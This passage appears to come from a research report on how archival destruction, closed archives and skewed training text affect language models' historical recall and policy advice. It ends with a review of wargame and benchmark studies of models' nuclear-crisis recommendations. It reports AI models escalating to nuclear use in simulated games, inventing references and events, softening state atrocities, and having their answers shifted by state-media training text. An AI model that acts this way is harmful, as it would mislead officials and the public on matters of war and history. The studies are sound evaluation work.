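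### Operation Legacy

British officials left much less to count. As colonies approached independence, officials had to decide which files to hand to the new governments. In a telegram of 3 May 1961, described in The National Archives' *Foreign and Commonwealth Office and predecessors*, the Colonial Office ruled that new governments should not receive papers that might embarrass Britain, other governments, police, soldiers, officials or informers, compromise intelligence sources, or be open to "unethical" use by the new ministers.

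Historians now call the project Operation Legacy. Officials burned files in India and Malaya, sank others in Lake Victoria and dumped Sarawak's in the South China Sea. Hurst writes that they destroyed the vast majority. In some colonies they removed individual papers from folders before handing the folders over, so the surviving files looked complete. Many administrations allowed only white officials to do this work or know about it.

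Britain secretly shipped about 20,000 more files home and kept them at Hanslope Park, a high-security government site north of London. In 2006 lawyers for Kenyans abused during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s asked for any papers still closed. According to *Breaking Open the Colonial Cupboard*, the Foreign Office lied, replying that it had already transferred everything to the public archives. It admitted in January 2011 that it held the files, after a court ordered it to investigate. In June 2013 the government agreed to pay £19.9 million in costs and compensation to more than 5,000 Kenyans.

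The 1961 rule made files more likely to disappear if they recorded abuses by soldiers and police. Military writers long held up Britain's colonial campaigns, particularly in Malaya, as models of how to defeat a rebellion with limited force while winning over the population. A government that learned about these campaigns from the surviving files would underestimate how much they had relied on coercion, and could expect restraint alone to produce the same results.

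The files are now formally open. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Colonial administration files* (2014) describes the exceptions as a very small percentage, but Banton (2023), in *A 'legacy of suspicion'*, reports that many documents are redacted and many others are closed for long periods. She also reports that the National Archives is making more than two million digital images of the files and will give each former colony's national archive a copy of that colony's files, but will not put the images on the internet. If so, a language model's information about the files will come mostly from what historians write about them.

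Hong Kong was an exception to nearly all of this. Hurst found no sign of mass destruction there, and Britain left nearly all the originals with the new administration. But some 88,000 of the colony's files, mostly copies, are still closed at Hanslope Park. Incoming governments in Africa, by contrast, often lost papers they needed for their daily work. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first leader, said the effect was like "a line drawn across our continuity".

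### Whose archives are open

American and British archives are still among the most open in the world, which also skews the available record toward those countries. Russia opened many Soviet files in the early 1990s but later restricted some of them again, and it never opened most of the intelligence files. China's foreign ministry began releasing its older papers in 2004 and withdrew most of them about a decade later. Cold War historians therefore rely heavily on American and British papers, even when writing about decisions made in Moscow and Beijing.

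Those papers let historians see Western leaders argue, hesitate and change their minds. Historians often know those leaders' opponents only from speeches, intelligence reports and the outcome, so Moscow and Beijing can appear more united and certain than they were. Someone who learned strategy from these histories might expect an adversary to follow a fixed plan, and so might give up too early on influencing a government that has not yet decided.

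In the 1980s Chinese editors published a telegram of 2 October 1950 in which Mao Zedong told Stalin that China would send troops to fight in the Korean War. Researchers later found a different message of that date in Russian archives, in which Mao said that many of his colleagues urged caution and that they had made no final decision. The historian Shen Zhihua concluded that Mao had drafted the first telegram but never sent it. China entered the war later that month, but its entry had been much less certain than its published documents suggested.

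Openness can also make a country look worse. O'Rourke could document 64 covert operations because the United States released the papers, and nobody can search the files of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in the same way. Her count covers only American operations, so it is not evidence that the Soviet Union interfered less.

### Decisions nobody wrote down

Even complete access to the files would not reveal a decision that nobody wrote down. Moss and Thomas argue that governments everywhere fail to create some of the records they should. Covert action gives them a particular reason not to create them. In Rovner and colleagues' roundtable, Jon Lindsay explains that leaders who want to be able to deny an operation tend to give ambiguous instructions to the people running it. A historian who finds such an order may still not know what it meant.

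In August 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower discussed Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese prime minister, with his National Security Council. Robert Johnson, who took notes at the meeting, told a Senate committee in 1975 that the president had said something that sounded to him like an order to assassinate Lumumba. The official record contains no such order, and others at the meeting did not remember one. Historians have to choose between Johnson's memory of the meeting fifteen years later and minutes that may have left out the order.

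Britain's Butler review of 2004 found that before the invasion of Iraq, ministers often briefed the cabinet orally, while detailed papers by officials went undiscussed. Messaging apps now make it even easier to leave no record. In March 2025 senior American officials planned air strikes in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with some messages set to disappear after one week and others after four. The public learned of the chat because the national security adviser had accidentally added a journalist. Records can also be lost by accident. Souza and colleagues cite an inspector general's finding that the State Department may never recover many senior officials' e-mails because of lost passwords and corrupted files.

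Diplomats also leave gaps in the record when they choose what to report. In 1977 and 1978 almost 6% of American cables about ten South American countries mentioned human rights, compared with less than 1% of those about nine Middle Eastern countries. Yet Freedom House rated Latin American and Middle Eastern governments as about equally repressive. Even if the State Department released all these cables, South America would still appear to have the more serious human rights problem.

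### What leaks and witnesses recover

Many secrets come out anyway. O'Rourke found that in about 70% of her covert cases, someone accused the United States at the time. Kenya's government knew by 1964 that Britain had removed files. In 2005, six years before the Foreign Office admitted it had them, the historians Caroline Elkins and David Anderson each published a book documenting British violence in Kenya. Many prominent scholars said the diplomatic cables released by WikiLeaks contained little new, although Parmar, in *Obama, Wikileaks and American Power*, thought the cables far more valuable. Foreign archives help too, as with Mao's telegram and the Israeli copy of the Sèvres agreement.

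In the Kenyan case, the hidden papers mostly corroborated what survivors had been saying for years, which is strong evidence that historians can learn about events while the files are closed. But an accusation is much weaker evidence than a document, because governments also face false accusations. A newspaper reader in 1960 would have found true charges mixed with false ones, and official denials of both. O'Rourke thinks scholars avoided studying covert regime change for a long time partly because the subject sounded like conspiracy theory.

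A language model can learn O'Rourke's totals from the open web, but it can learn much less there about recent decisions. Under a 25-year rule, most of the secret papers on the war in Afghanistan and the invasion of Iraq only start to become due for declassification in the late 2020s, and those on drone campaigns and cyberattacks mostly later. Leaders who now ask for advice on a covert operation are likely to want lessons from those years, for which the public record still consists largely of leaks, memoirs and official statements.

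## How does a skewed body of text change what a model says?

Leaks, memoirs and official statements can have more or less weight in a model's answers than in its training text. A model can learn a fact and still fail to mention it, or be trained on two contradictory accounts and repeat only one. Experiments suggest that what a model says depends on how often a claim appears, whether the false versions of it agree with each other, how reliable the sources look, and which language they are in.

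### How often a claim appears

People seldom write down what everyone knows. In English text, "people murder" appears more often than "people breathe". Researchers call this mismatch between text and the world reporting bias, and usually credit a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains that people write to communicate, and they rarely have a reason to tell anyone that somebody breathed. Early language models trained on such text got the relative likelihood of breathing and murder wrong. Disputes that diplomats settle without fuss are seldom written about, for much the same reason.

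In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) report that developers overcame the original problem of reporting bias by compiling large collections of common-sense statements. The researchers then asked whether scale alone could overcome the same bias in models that connect images with text. Someone who posts a photograph of a crowd will probably write "at the game today!" rather than count the people in it. In one large web dataset, only about 0.1% of captions described the relative positions of things. On tests of position, counting, negation and the order of events, open-source models scored an average of 54 points below humans. More data, bigger models and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap, but asking caption writers for the missing details helped.

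Image captions are very different from diplomacy, but they illustrate the earlier point that more text of the same kind does not correct a skew. Anyone could fill the gap in common sense by writing down facts such as that people breathe, but this method can't recover a dispute that left no record.

Frequency also affects which facts a model can recall. In 2023 Kandpal and co-authors reported that models answered factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents mentioned the person or thing in question. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined this finding with the size of the model. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. An automated system compared the title, authors, date and other details of nearly 9,000 references with real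 publications. For 16 models of known size, one formula accounted for about 60% of the variation in quality:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and S is the number of published works on the topic. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Smith and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the data. On average, a topic with ten times as many works scored about 0.08 higher. A thousandfold difference would therefore add about 0.24, roughly as much as a tenfold increase in model size added within Meta's Llama family.

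The number of published works only approximates the number of training documents, and well-studied topics may be easier for other reasons. If the same pattern holds for history, models will recall a famous crisis more accurately than an obscure one that was just as instructive. The difference may be hard to notice. The models returned 8,913 of the 9,120 references the researchers requested, so they rarely gave a shorter list when the literature was thin. A model that behaved the same way when a government asked it for ten precedents would supply ten, including some it had made up.

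Frequency also matters in later training. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examines models whose pretraining continues on updated documents. The best predictor of whether a model would learn new facts about an entity was how often it had already encountered that entity. For rare entities, any gains were small and short-lived, and the models never learned some of the facts.

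### Why consistent errors survive

These results concern whether a model can recall a fact, not which version it will give when its corpus contains several. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied contradictory documents by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random for some models, while for others every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

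Krestnikov then measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total probability it gave to that solution and all the wrong ones the experiment could have generated. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%. When the errors in the corpus were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, a modest preference for the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models of up to three billion parameters also scored about 50% when the errors were consistent.

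When the two sides were unequal, the models usually preferred the more common one. They preferred a consistent false rule in 72% of comparisons when it supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

Scattered errors are also weaker because they divide the probability among many wrong answers. Suppose that half the documents about an event are right and the other half contain ten different mistakes, each equally common. A model that copies these frequencies will give the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The right answer will be the most likely one even though nothing in the model favors the truth. When Krestnikov had his 86-million-parameter models write out solutions, those trained on random errors were correct 52.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those trained on consistent errors.

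Krestnikov found a similar result with ordinary prose. He altered Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. But one consistent false rule of a different design did fare worse than the truth, and he cannot explain why. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and go through post-training.

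If large models behave at all similarly, a coordinated account has an advantage over the same number of independent mistakes. Küchler's guidelines and Halder's review committees gave the German generals' studies this kind of consistency. In Krestnikov's experiments, however, the correct solutions were also consistent, and true historical testimony often isn't. Honest witnesses contradict each other, as Sorensen and Bundy did about how many people approved the offer on the missiles in Turkey. Officials who have agreed on a cover story will all tell it the same way, so the true accounts may be the ones at a disadvantage.

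### Signs of reliability

Models that use retrieval often have to choose between conflicting documents in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether models then consider who made each claim, as a careful reader would. The researchers gave 13 models pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed about one fact, such as a date of birth, and named different invented sources. The researchers used 7,440 such conflicts and reversed the order of the tables to cancel out any preference for the first or second.

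Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government bodies and newspapers over individuals and social media users, and government bodies usually came first. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's. Putting two users' names above a single table made much less difference, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text rather than the number of sources. This could mislead models on subjects such as the Cuban missile crisis, where many books rely on one memoir.

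Telling the models to weigh the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when given that option, although nothing in the tables could settle the conflict. Users also couldn't reliably learn a model's preferences by asking about them. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 tests.

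*The SMeL Test* (2025) also puts contradictory sources in the prompt, and no model it tested consistently relied on the trustworthy one. Llama models gave more weight to whichever source came first, while OpenAI's GPT-4o often favored the last. So a user could get a different answer by pasting the same documents in a different order.

Trusting government sources is sensible for dates of birth, but it can be exactly the wrong approach for secret decisions. In January 1957, for example, the official account of Suez was false, and the rumours from Paris were closer to the truth.

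### Six studies of state media

Some governments publish so much that they can affect a model's answers even when no one shows it a particular document. Their influence is greater in languages with less text, where a single large publisher can supply much of what a model learns about a country's politics. In one release of Common Crawl from late 2025, 42% of the content was in English and only 6.5% in Russian, the next most common language, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025).

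*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, July 2026), reports six studies of this influence, most of them about China. The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the ideas of Xi Jinping.

The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, an openly available corpus derived from Common Crawl. Of its 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long runs of words with the state articles, though they were generally not complete copies. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of the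 matching documents in place.

The report compares this total with the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia and finds it about 41 times as large. But the total counts pages that share wording with state media, which can spread to other sites, while the Wikipedia figure counts only pages hosted by Wikipedia. The researchers also searched for wording from Wikipedia in the same way, and in this fairer comparison the state articles still had 12 times as many matches.

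Companies do not publish the training corpora of their commercial models, so the second study looked for indirect evidence. The researchers gave models the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models had seen the wording in training, though not that it affected their opinions.

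In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested that effect by experiment. They took Llama 2, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects from the same years, or general Chinese web pages. They gave each version the same English post-training, then asked it about Chinese politics. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

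When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democracy. The training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in those that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

Because the researchers controlled the training text, this study shows cause and effect, but it does not show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese articles last, and later training text tends to influence a model more. The researchers repeat this caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. A developer training a model from scratch would mix such articles with billions of other documents.

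For the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that evaluators could not tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions. When an AI model did the judging, the figure for questions about China was higher for the more capable models. It was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the more advanced GPT-4o, and it rose from 68.8% to 88.2% between a smaller and a larger model from Anthropic.

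The fifth study found the same pattern using questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Both audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they cannot show why. People who write in Chinese might be more favourable to China even without state influence, or companies might do less post-training in Chinese.

The sixth study extended beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In countries with less press freedom, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical. The same trend did not appear for questions about the United States or China, so it can't be explained just by some languages producing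 more favourable answers in general.

This is a correlation between countries, and countries with a restricted press differ from others in many ways. The comparison also cannot separate two effects of state control on a model's training text. A government can add praise by publishing it, and can reduce criticism by preventing journalists from publishing it.

The journal took almost a year and a half to review the article, and by the time it appeared, companies had essentially retired the models it covered. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the analyses on newer models and put the results on a companion website. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, answers in the national language again favoured those in power more where the press was less free. Newer models also completed the Chinese state phrases much more often than the older ones had. The findings are thus not limited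 to obsolete models, but the correlation still does not prove causation.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a great deal of text, repeats the same phrases, and publishes in a language that few others use. The US Army and the State Department meet the first condition and often the second, but they compete with an enormous amount of other writing in English. An official account of a war in a small country with a restricted press may face much less competition.

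### Romanian history in four languages

Governments and historians in neighbouring countries often disagree about the past, so a model might learn a different history in each language. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, put 14 disputed statements to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. A medievalist helped to choose and word the statements. One statement was that Transylvania had a mainly Romanian population in 1918, before a peace treaty confirmed its transfer from Hungary to Romania. The models answered yes or no, then rated their agreement from 1 to 10, then wrote a short essay.

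In every language, the models nearly always agreed that the Romanian lands had been integrated into the Ottoman Empire to varying degrees, and that Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust. Their answers differed between languages on subjects closer to national pride. Answers in Hungarian matched the overall consensus on Transylvania's population only 38% of the time. Answers in Russian matched the consensus only 15% of the time on whether the communist leader Nicolae Ceauşescu's early contributions to the people's welfare were "irrefutable".

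The models were also inconsistent within a single language. Cocu and colleagues asked each yes-or-no question four times under the same conditions. The models gave the same answer all four times in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. Some models also answered yes to a statement and then gave it a low rating.

This instability makes some of the differences between languages hard to interpret, since part of the variation would occur anyway. Fourteen statements are also very few, and several combine fact with judgement. A census cannot settle, for example, whether the Treaty of Trianon was "a historical injustice" to Hungarians. Cocu and colleagues attribute the differences to the national narratives in each language's training text, which is plausible, but they did not examine any training text. The practical risk for users is the same whatever the cause.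 Two governments that consult the same model about their shared history, each in its own language, may both become more confident that they are right. Recommendations about nuclear weapons can also vary with language.

### Leaving out the worst facts

A model can also mislead without taking a side in a dispute. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) compiled 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. They paired a factual account of each event with a distorted one that a government or political movement had promoted. They asked five AI models about each event in 11 ways, including a plain question and requests for a policy brief, a museum label and a speech. Three other models judged whether the answers were closer to the factual account or the distorted one.

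With neutral requests, between 10.6% and 31.6% of the answers failed to give the accurate account, depending on the model. Few of these answers endorsed the distorted account outright. For three of the five models, the most common failure was to mention the event but omit or soften its worst facts, such as by calling a state-caused famine "agricultural difficulties". Grok-3-mini had the lowest overall failure rate, but when it failed, it was more likely to present the two accounts as equally valid.

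The rates varied considerably by format. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and lowest for fact checks, structured data records and history textbooks. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because a debate exercise asks for both sides and the judges could count an answer that gave both as false balance. That explanation doesn't apply to museum labels, though, and the same models did better when they were asked for a fact check, which made it clear that accuracy was the point.

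In one example, a model was asked to write a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident in 1957, without being told which one. The intended subject was the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals and Soviet officials covered it up. The model instead described a dam that burst and killed hundreds of people. It had invented a disaster rather than repeated Soviet propaganda, so a count of distorted answers can include failures of recall, especially for events that a government kept quiet.

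When the researchers explicitly requested the distorted account, between 80.7% and 96.9% of the answers were not factual. Here the models were mostly following instructions, and a person who agreed to write a speech defending a government might produce something similar. The result is therefore little evidence of what the models had learned, but it does show that an official who wants a flattering precedent can get one by asking for it.

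Explanations for the differences between countries are speculative. Events in Germany and Russia had low rates of 11.4% and 12.2%, and Ortu and colleagues suggest that extensive documentation and international agreement about Nazi and Stalinist crimes may have helped. The United Kingdom's rate was 22.7%, but the researchers did not test whether this was connected with the colonial files that British officials burned. Iran had the highest rate, based on a single event.

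No historians took part in the project, and the scores depended heavily on which AI model judged the answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, one judge rated 8% of the answers to neutral requests as not factual, and another rated 28% that way. In a check on 30 answers, the AI judges' majority verdict matched that of five human raters 86% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the three AI judges broadly agreed on which models did better.

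### Knowing a fact and using it in advice

The effect of format suggests that a model may have stored a fact and still leave it out of its answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured a simpler version of this gap by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared, and whether it could recall the fact by asking differently worded questions without the passage.

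The best models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. They had stored almost as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. When the models could work through intermediate steps before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

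The direction of the question also affected whether the models could recall a fact. A model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first concert, but fail to name the band when asked which one played its first concert at that club. In multiple-choice tests, however, the models recognised the answer equally well in both directions.

Advice often requires recall in the harder direction, from a situation to its precedent. A student who asks how the Cuban missile crisis ended has already named the event. A minister might instead describe an adversary's new missile base and ask what to do, and the model then has to connect the situation to the crisis and recall the secret bargain over Turkey. Staff who already know about the bargain can ask about it and get a correct answer, but they least need the reminder.

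Calderon and colleagues tested factual questions, not advice, and their facts were not in dispute. Their distinction can still be extended by one step:

P(used) = P(stored) × P(recalled if stored) × P(used if recalled)

Suppose a model has stored 97% of the relevant facts, recalls 70% of those, and uses half of what it recalls. The first two figures are close to the results for the best models when they had to answer immediately, but the third is invented. In this example, about 34% of the facts reach the model's advice. Storing every fact would raise this only to 35%, unless the extra documents also made the facts easier to recall, as they may for popular subjects. A developer would improve the advice more by improving recall or by training the model to look for precedents that the user has not mentioned.

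A model can mention a fact in its advice without that fact having affected the recommendation. In wargames, models sometimes cite historical precedents, but they might have recommended the same action without them. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same crisis many times, including the precedent in only half the prompts, and comparing the recommendations.

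## What do models recommend in crises and strategy problems?

A model can recall a precedent and still give advice that ignores it, so researchers also test the advice. Most of these tests are about war and diplomacy. The results vary a great deal between models and depend heavily on the form of the question.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports the most alarming figures. Payne had three AI models play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne loosely based the two fictional countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other has a much larger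 army.

On each turn a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, announces what it intends to do and then chooses an action, which may differ from the announcement. Both sides act at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models receive a description of each action but not the score the program uses for how escalatory it is.

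In 20 of the 21 games (95%), play reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited nuclear strike on a military target. Payne counted every action that scored at least as high as such a strike, and two of the higher-scoring actions are only threats to attack cities, so the share of games with an actual nuclear explosion could be somewhat lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulates accidents raised a lesser nuclear action chosen by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

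Payne also reports that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Eight of the 30 actions are concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and the models never used any of them, even when they were losing. But they chose "Return to Start Line" 45 times, in about 7% of their moves, which sends all forces back to their pre-crisis positions. Many diplomats would call that a withdrawal, so it is more exact to say that the models never proposed a ceasefire or gave up anything they had held at the start.

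Behaviour changed sharply when a game had a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in only 17% of its games and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. A test using only the open-ended games would have made GPT-5.2 look very cautious. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

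The rules of the game also reward escalation. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to how much further it escalated, and a large enough territorial lead wins the game. Several briefings encourage escalation too. One warns that allies will defect if the leader looks weak. Another, in which the enemy seems about to launch a nuclear attack, advises that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". A model that escalated after reading this was partly following its briefing's advice. But the rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

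Threats rarely worked in these games. After one side took any nuclear action, from a warning upwards, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Earlier wargames suggested a similar pattern. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites one in which all five models were prone to sudden escalation.

### One question at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler format, in which models read a short scenario and pick one response from a list. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, and the company Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate a crisis or war. The other 75 are split equally among arms control, efforts to stop another country's nuclear programme,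 and decisions about whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the countries and added sentences about, for example, threats to the state's survival, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

The escalation questions offer five choices: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, and the use of nuclear weapons. Models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers. ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM the highest, and both are from Chinese developers. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose the use of nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did.

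Three models made nuclear choices more often when given added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek. The other five models showed no clear change.

The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of these prompts, a model's five answers included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one. Some disagreement is expected because the researchers used a setting that allows random variation and shuffled the options each time. But people who use these models normally get random variation too. A model could therefore advise one official to threaten nuclear war and, a minute later, advise a colleague who asked the same question to avoid it.

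A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

A model's choices in a crisis were a poor guide to its answers on other nuclear questions. Claude chose nuclear options relatively rarely, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini and GLM refused about 70% of the time. The models barely differed on whether to build nuclear weapons, with at least 99% of each model's answers against it.

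The refusals on arms control may be largely due to the list of options, which contained only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as a real negotiator probably would. On the escalation questions, models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 answers, and most of the alternatives they proposed resembled a listed option.

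### Why the two nuclear figures cannot be compared

The two studies' figures on nuclear weapons, 95% and 2%, count different things, and the models faced very different tasks, so the figures are not comparable rates of nuclear use.

| | *AI Arms and Influence* | Jensen and colleagues, escalation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Two invented nuclear powers | Nine real nuclear-armed states |
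| Opponent | Another model or a copy of the same one | None |
| Length | Up to 40 turns | One question |
| Choices | 30 actions | Five options |
| Result of escalating | Can gain territory and win the game | None |
| What the main figure counts | Games that reached the tactical nuclear level at least once | Single answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use |

The last row alone makes a large difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and with two players that means about 31 choices in each game. If every choice has the same chance r of being nuclear, independently of the others, the chance of at least one nuclear choice among n choices is

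1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at 2% and n at 31, the result is about 47%, so a model that almost never chose a nuclear strike in single questions could be involved in one in nearly half of such games. To reach 95%, r, the rate per choice, would have to be about 9%. In a real game, one nuclear strike makes another more likely, so strikes would cluster in some games, and r would have to be even higher to reach 95%.

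By the same arithmetic, the two studies' results on threats are much closer. ERNIE's 8% was the lowest rate of nuclear choices in the benchmark, but at that rate a nuclear threat or strike would occur in about 92% of games with 31 choices. In Payne's tournament, at least one side made some kind of nuclear signal in every game. The studies therefore differ mainly in how often nuclear weapons were actually used. That difference could come from the models, the opponents, the rules or the briefings. No one has yet run the same models through both tests while changing one of these factors at a time.

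### Advice to different countries

CSIS and Scale AI had already built a broader test of foreign policy advice. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios involving escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They inserted different countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions.

In escalation questions with two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama models advised the United States and Britain to use force in more than half of their answers. No model advised China, India or Russia to use force that often. The pattern largely held when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. The researchers' summary, CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, also lists France among the countries that models were more likely to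 push towards escalation than Russia or China. The technical paper gives separate results only for the other five countries, so less published detail supports the claim about France.

In the nuclear benchmark, by contrast, the United States had the lowest rate of nuclear choices of the nine countries. Averaged across the eight models, the rate was about 10% when the United States was the country asking for advice, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 31% for North Korea. France's rate was close to Russia's, and China's was just below Britain's, so the order does not follow a simple division between Western countries and the rest.

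These results can both be true because the two tests measured different things. The 2025 test mostly covered conventional force, and its escalation options did not separate nuclear weapons from other kinds of attack. The nuclear benchmark's main figure excludes conventional force, so advice that Washington bomb an enemy with conventional weapons would count as non-nuclear. A model could easily recommend force to the United States more often and nuclear threats less often. That advice might be sensible, because the United States has the strongest conventional forces and so needs nuclear threats less than North Korea does.

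The models were different too. The researchers ran the commercial models for the 2025 test in December 2024, and the nuclear benchmark used later generations. To find out whether advice to the United States has really changed, someone would have to ask the newer models the old questions.

Even within the earlier test, the number of options affected which models looked aggressive. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but mostly chose to threaten force when it had that option too. Models from the same family also differed widely. With three options, the smaller Llama model recommended force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger one, so a government could change the advice it receives just by switching to a cheaper version of the same product.

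Neither test has a list of correct answers. A higher rate of escalation for one country is a bias only if the country's circumstances don't justify it. In a sample of explanations from the nuclear benchmark, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A model that ignored this policy would treat countries more equally, but its advice would leave out a relevant fact about China.

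### Human players as a comparison

One way to judge a model's advice is to compare it with the advice people give on the same problem. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security specialists play a wargame in 21 teams. The game is set in the Taiwan Strait, where an American aircraft carrier group faces a large number of small Chinese militia vessels. The players advise the president, first on the crisis itself and on the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then on what to do after the weapon has caused Chinese casualties. In separate runs, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simulate a whole team.

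In a later version of the study, Lamparth and colleagues increased the sample to 214 specialists in 48 teams and added GPT-4o. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the specialists chose them could not be distinguished from chance. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Although GPT-3.5 resembled the specialists on the most actions, it was more likely than the newer models to fire at Chinese vessels.

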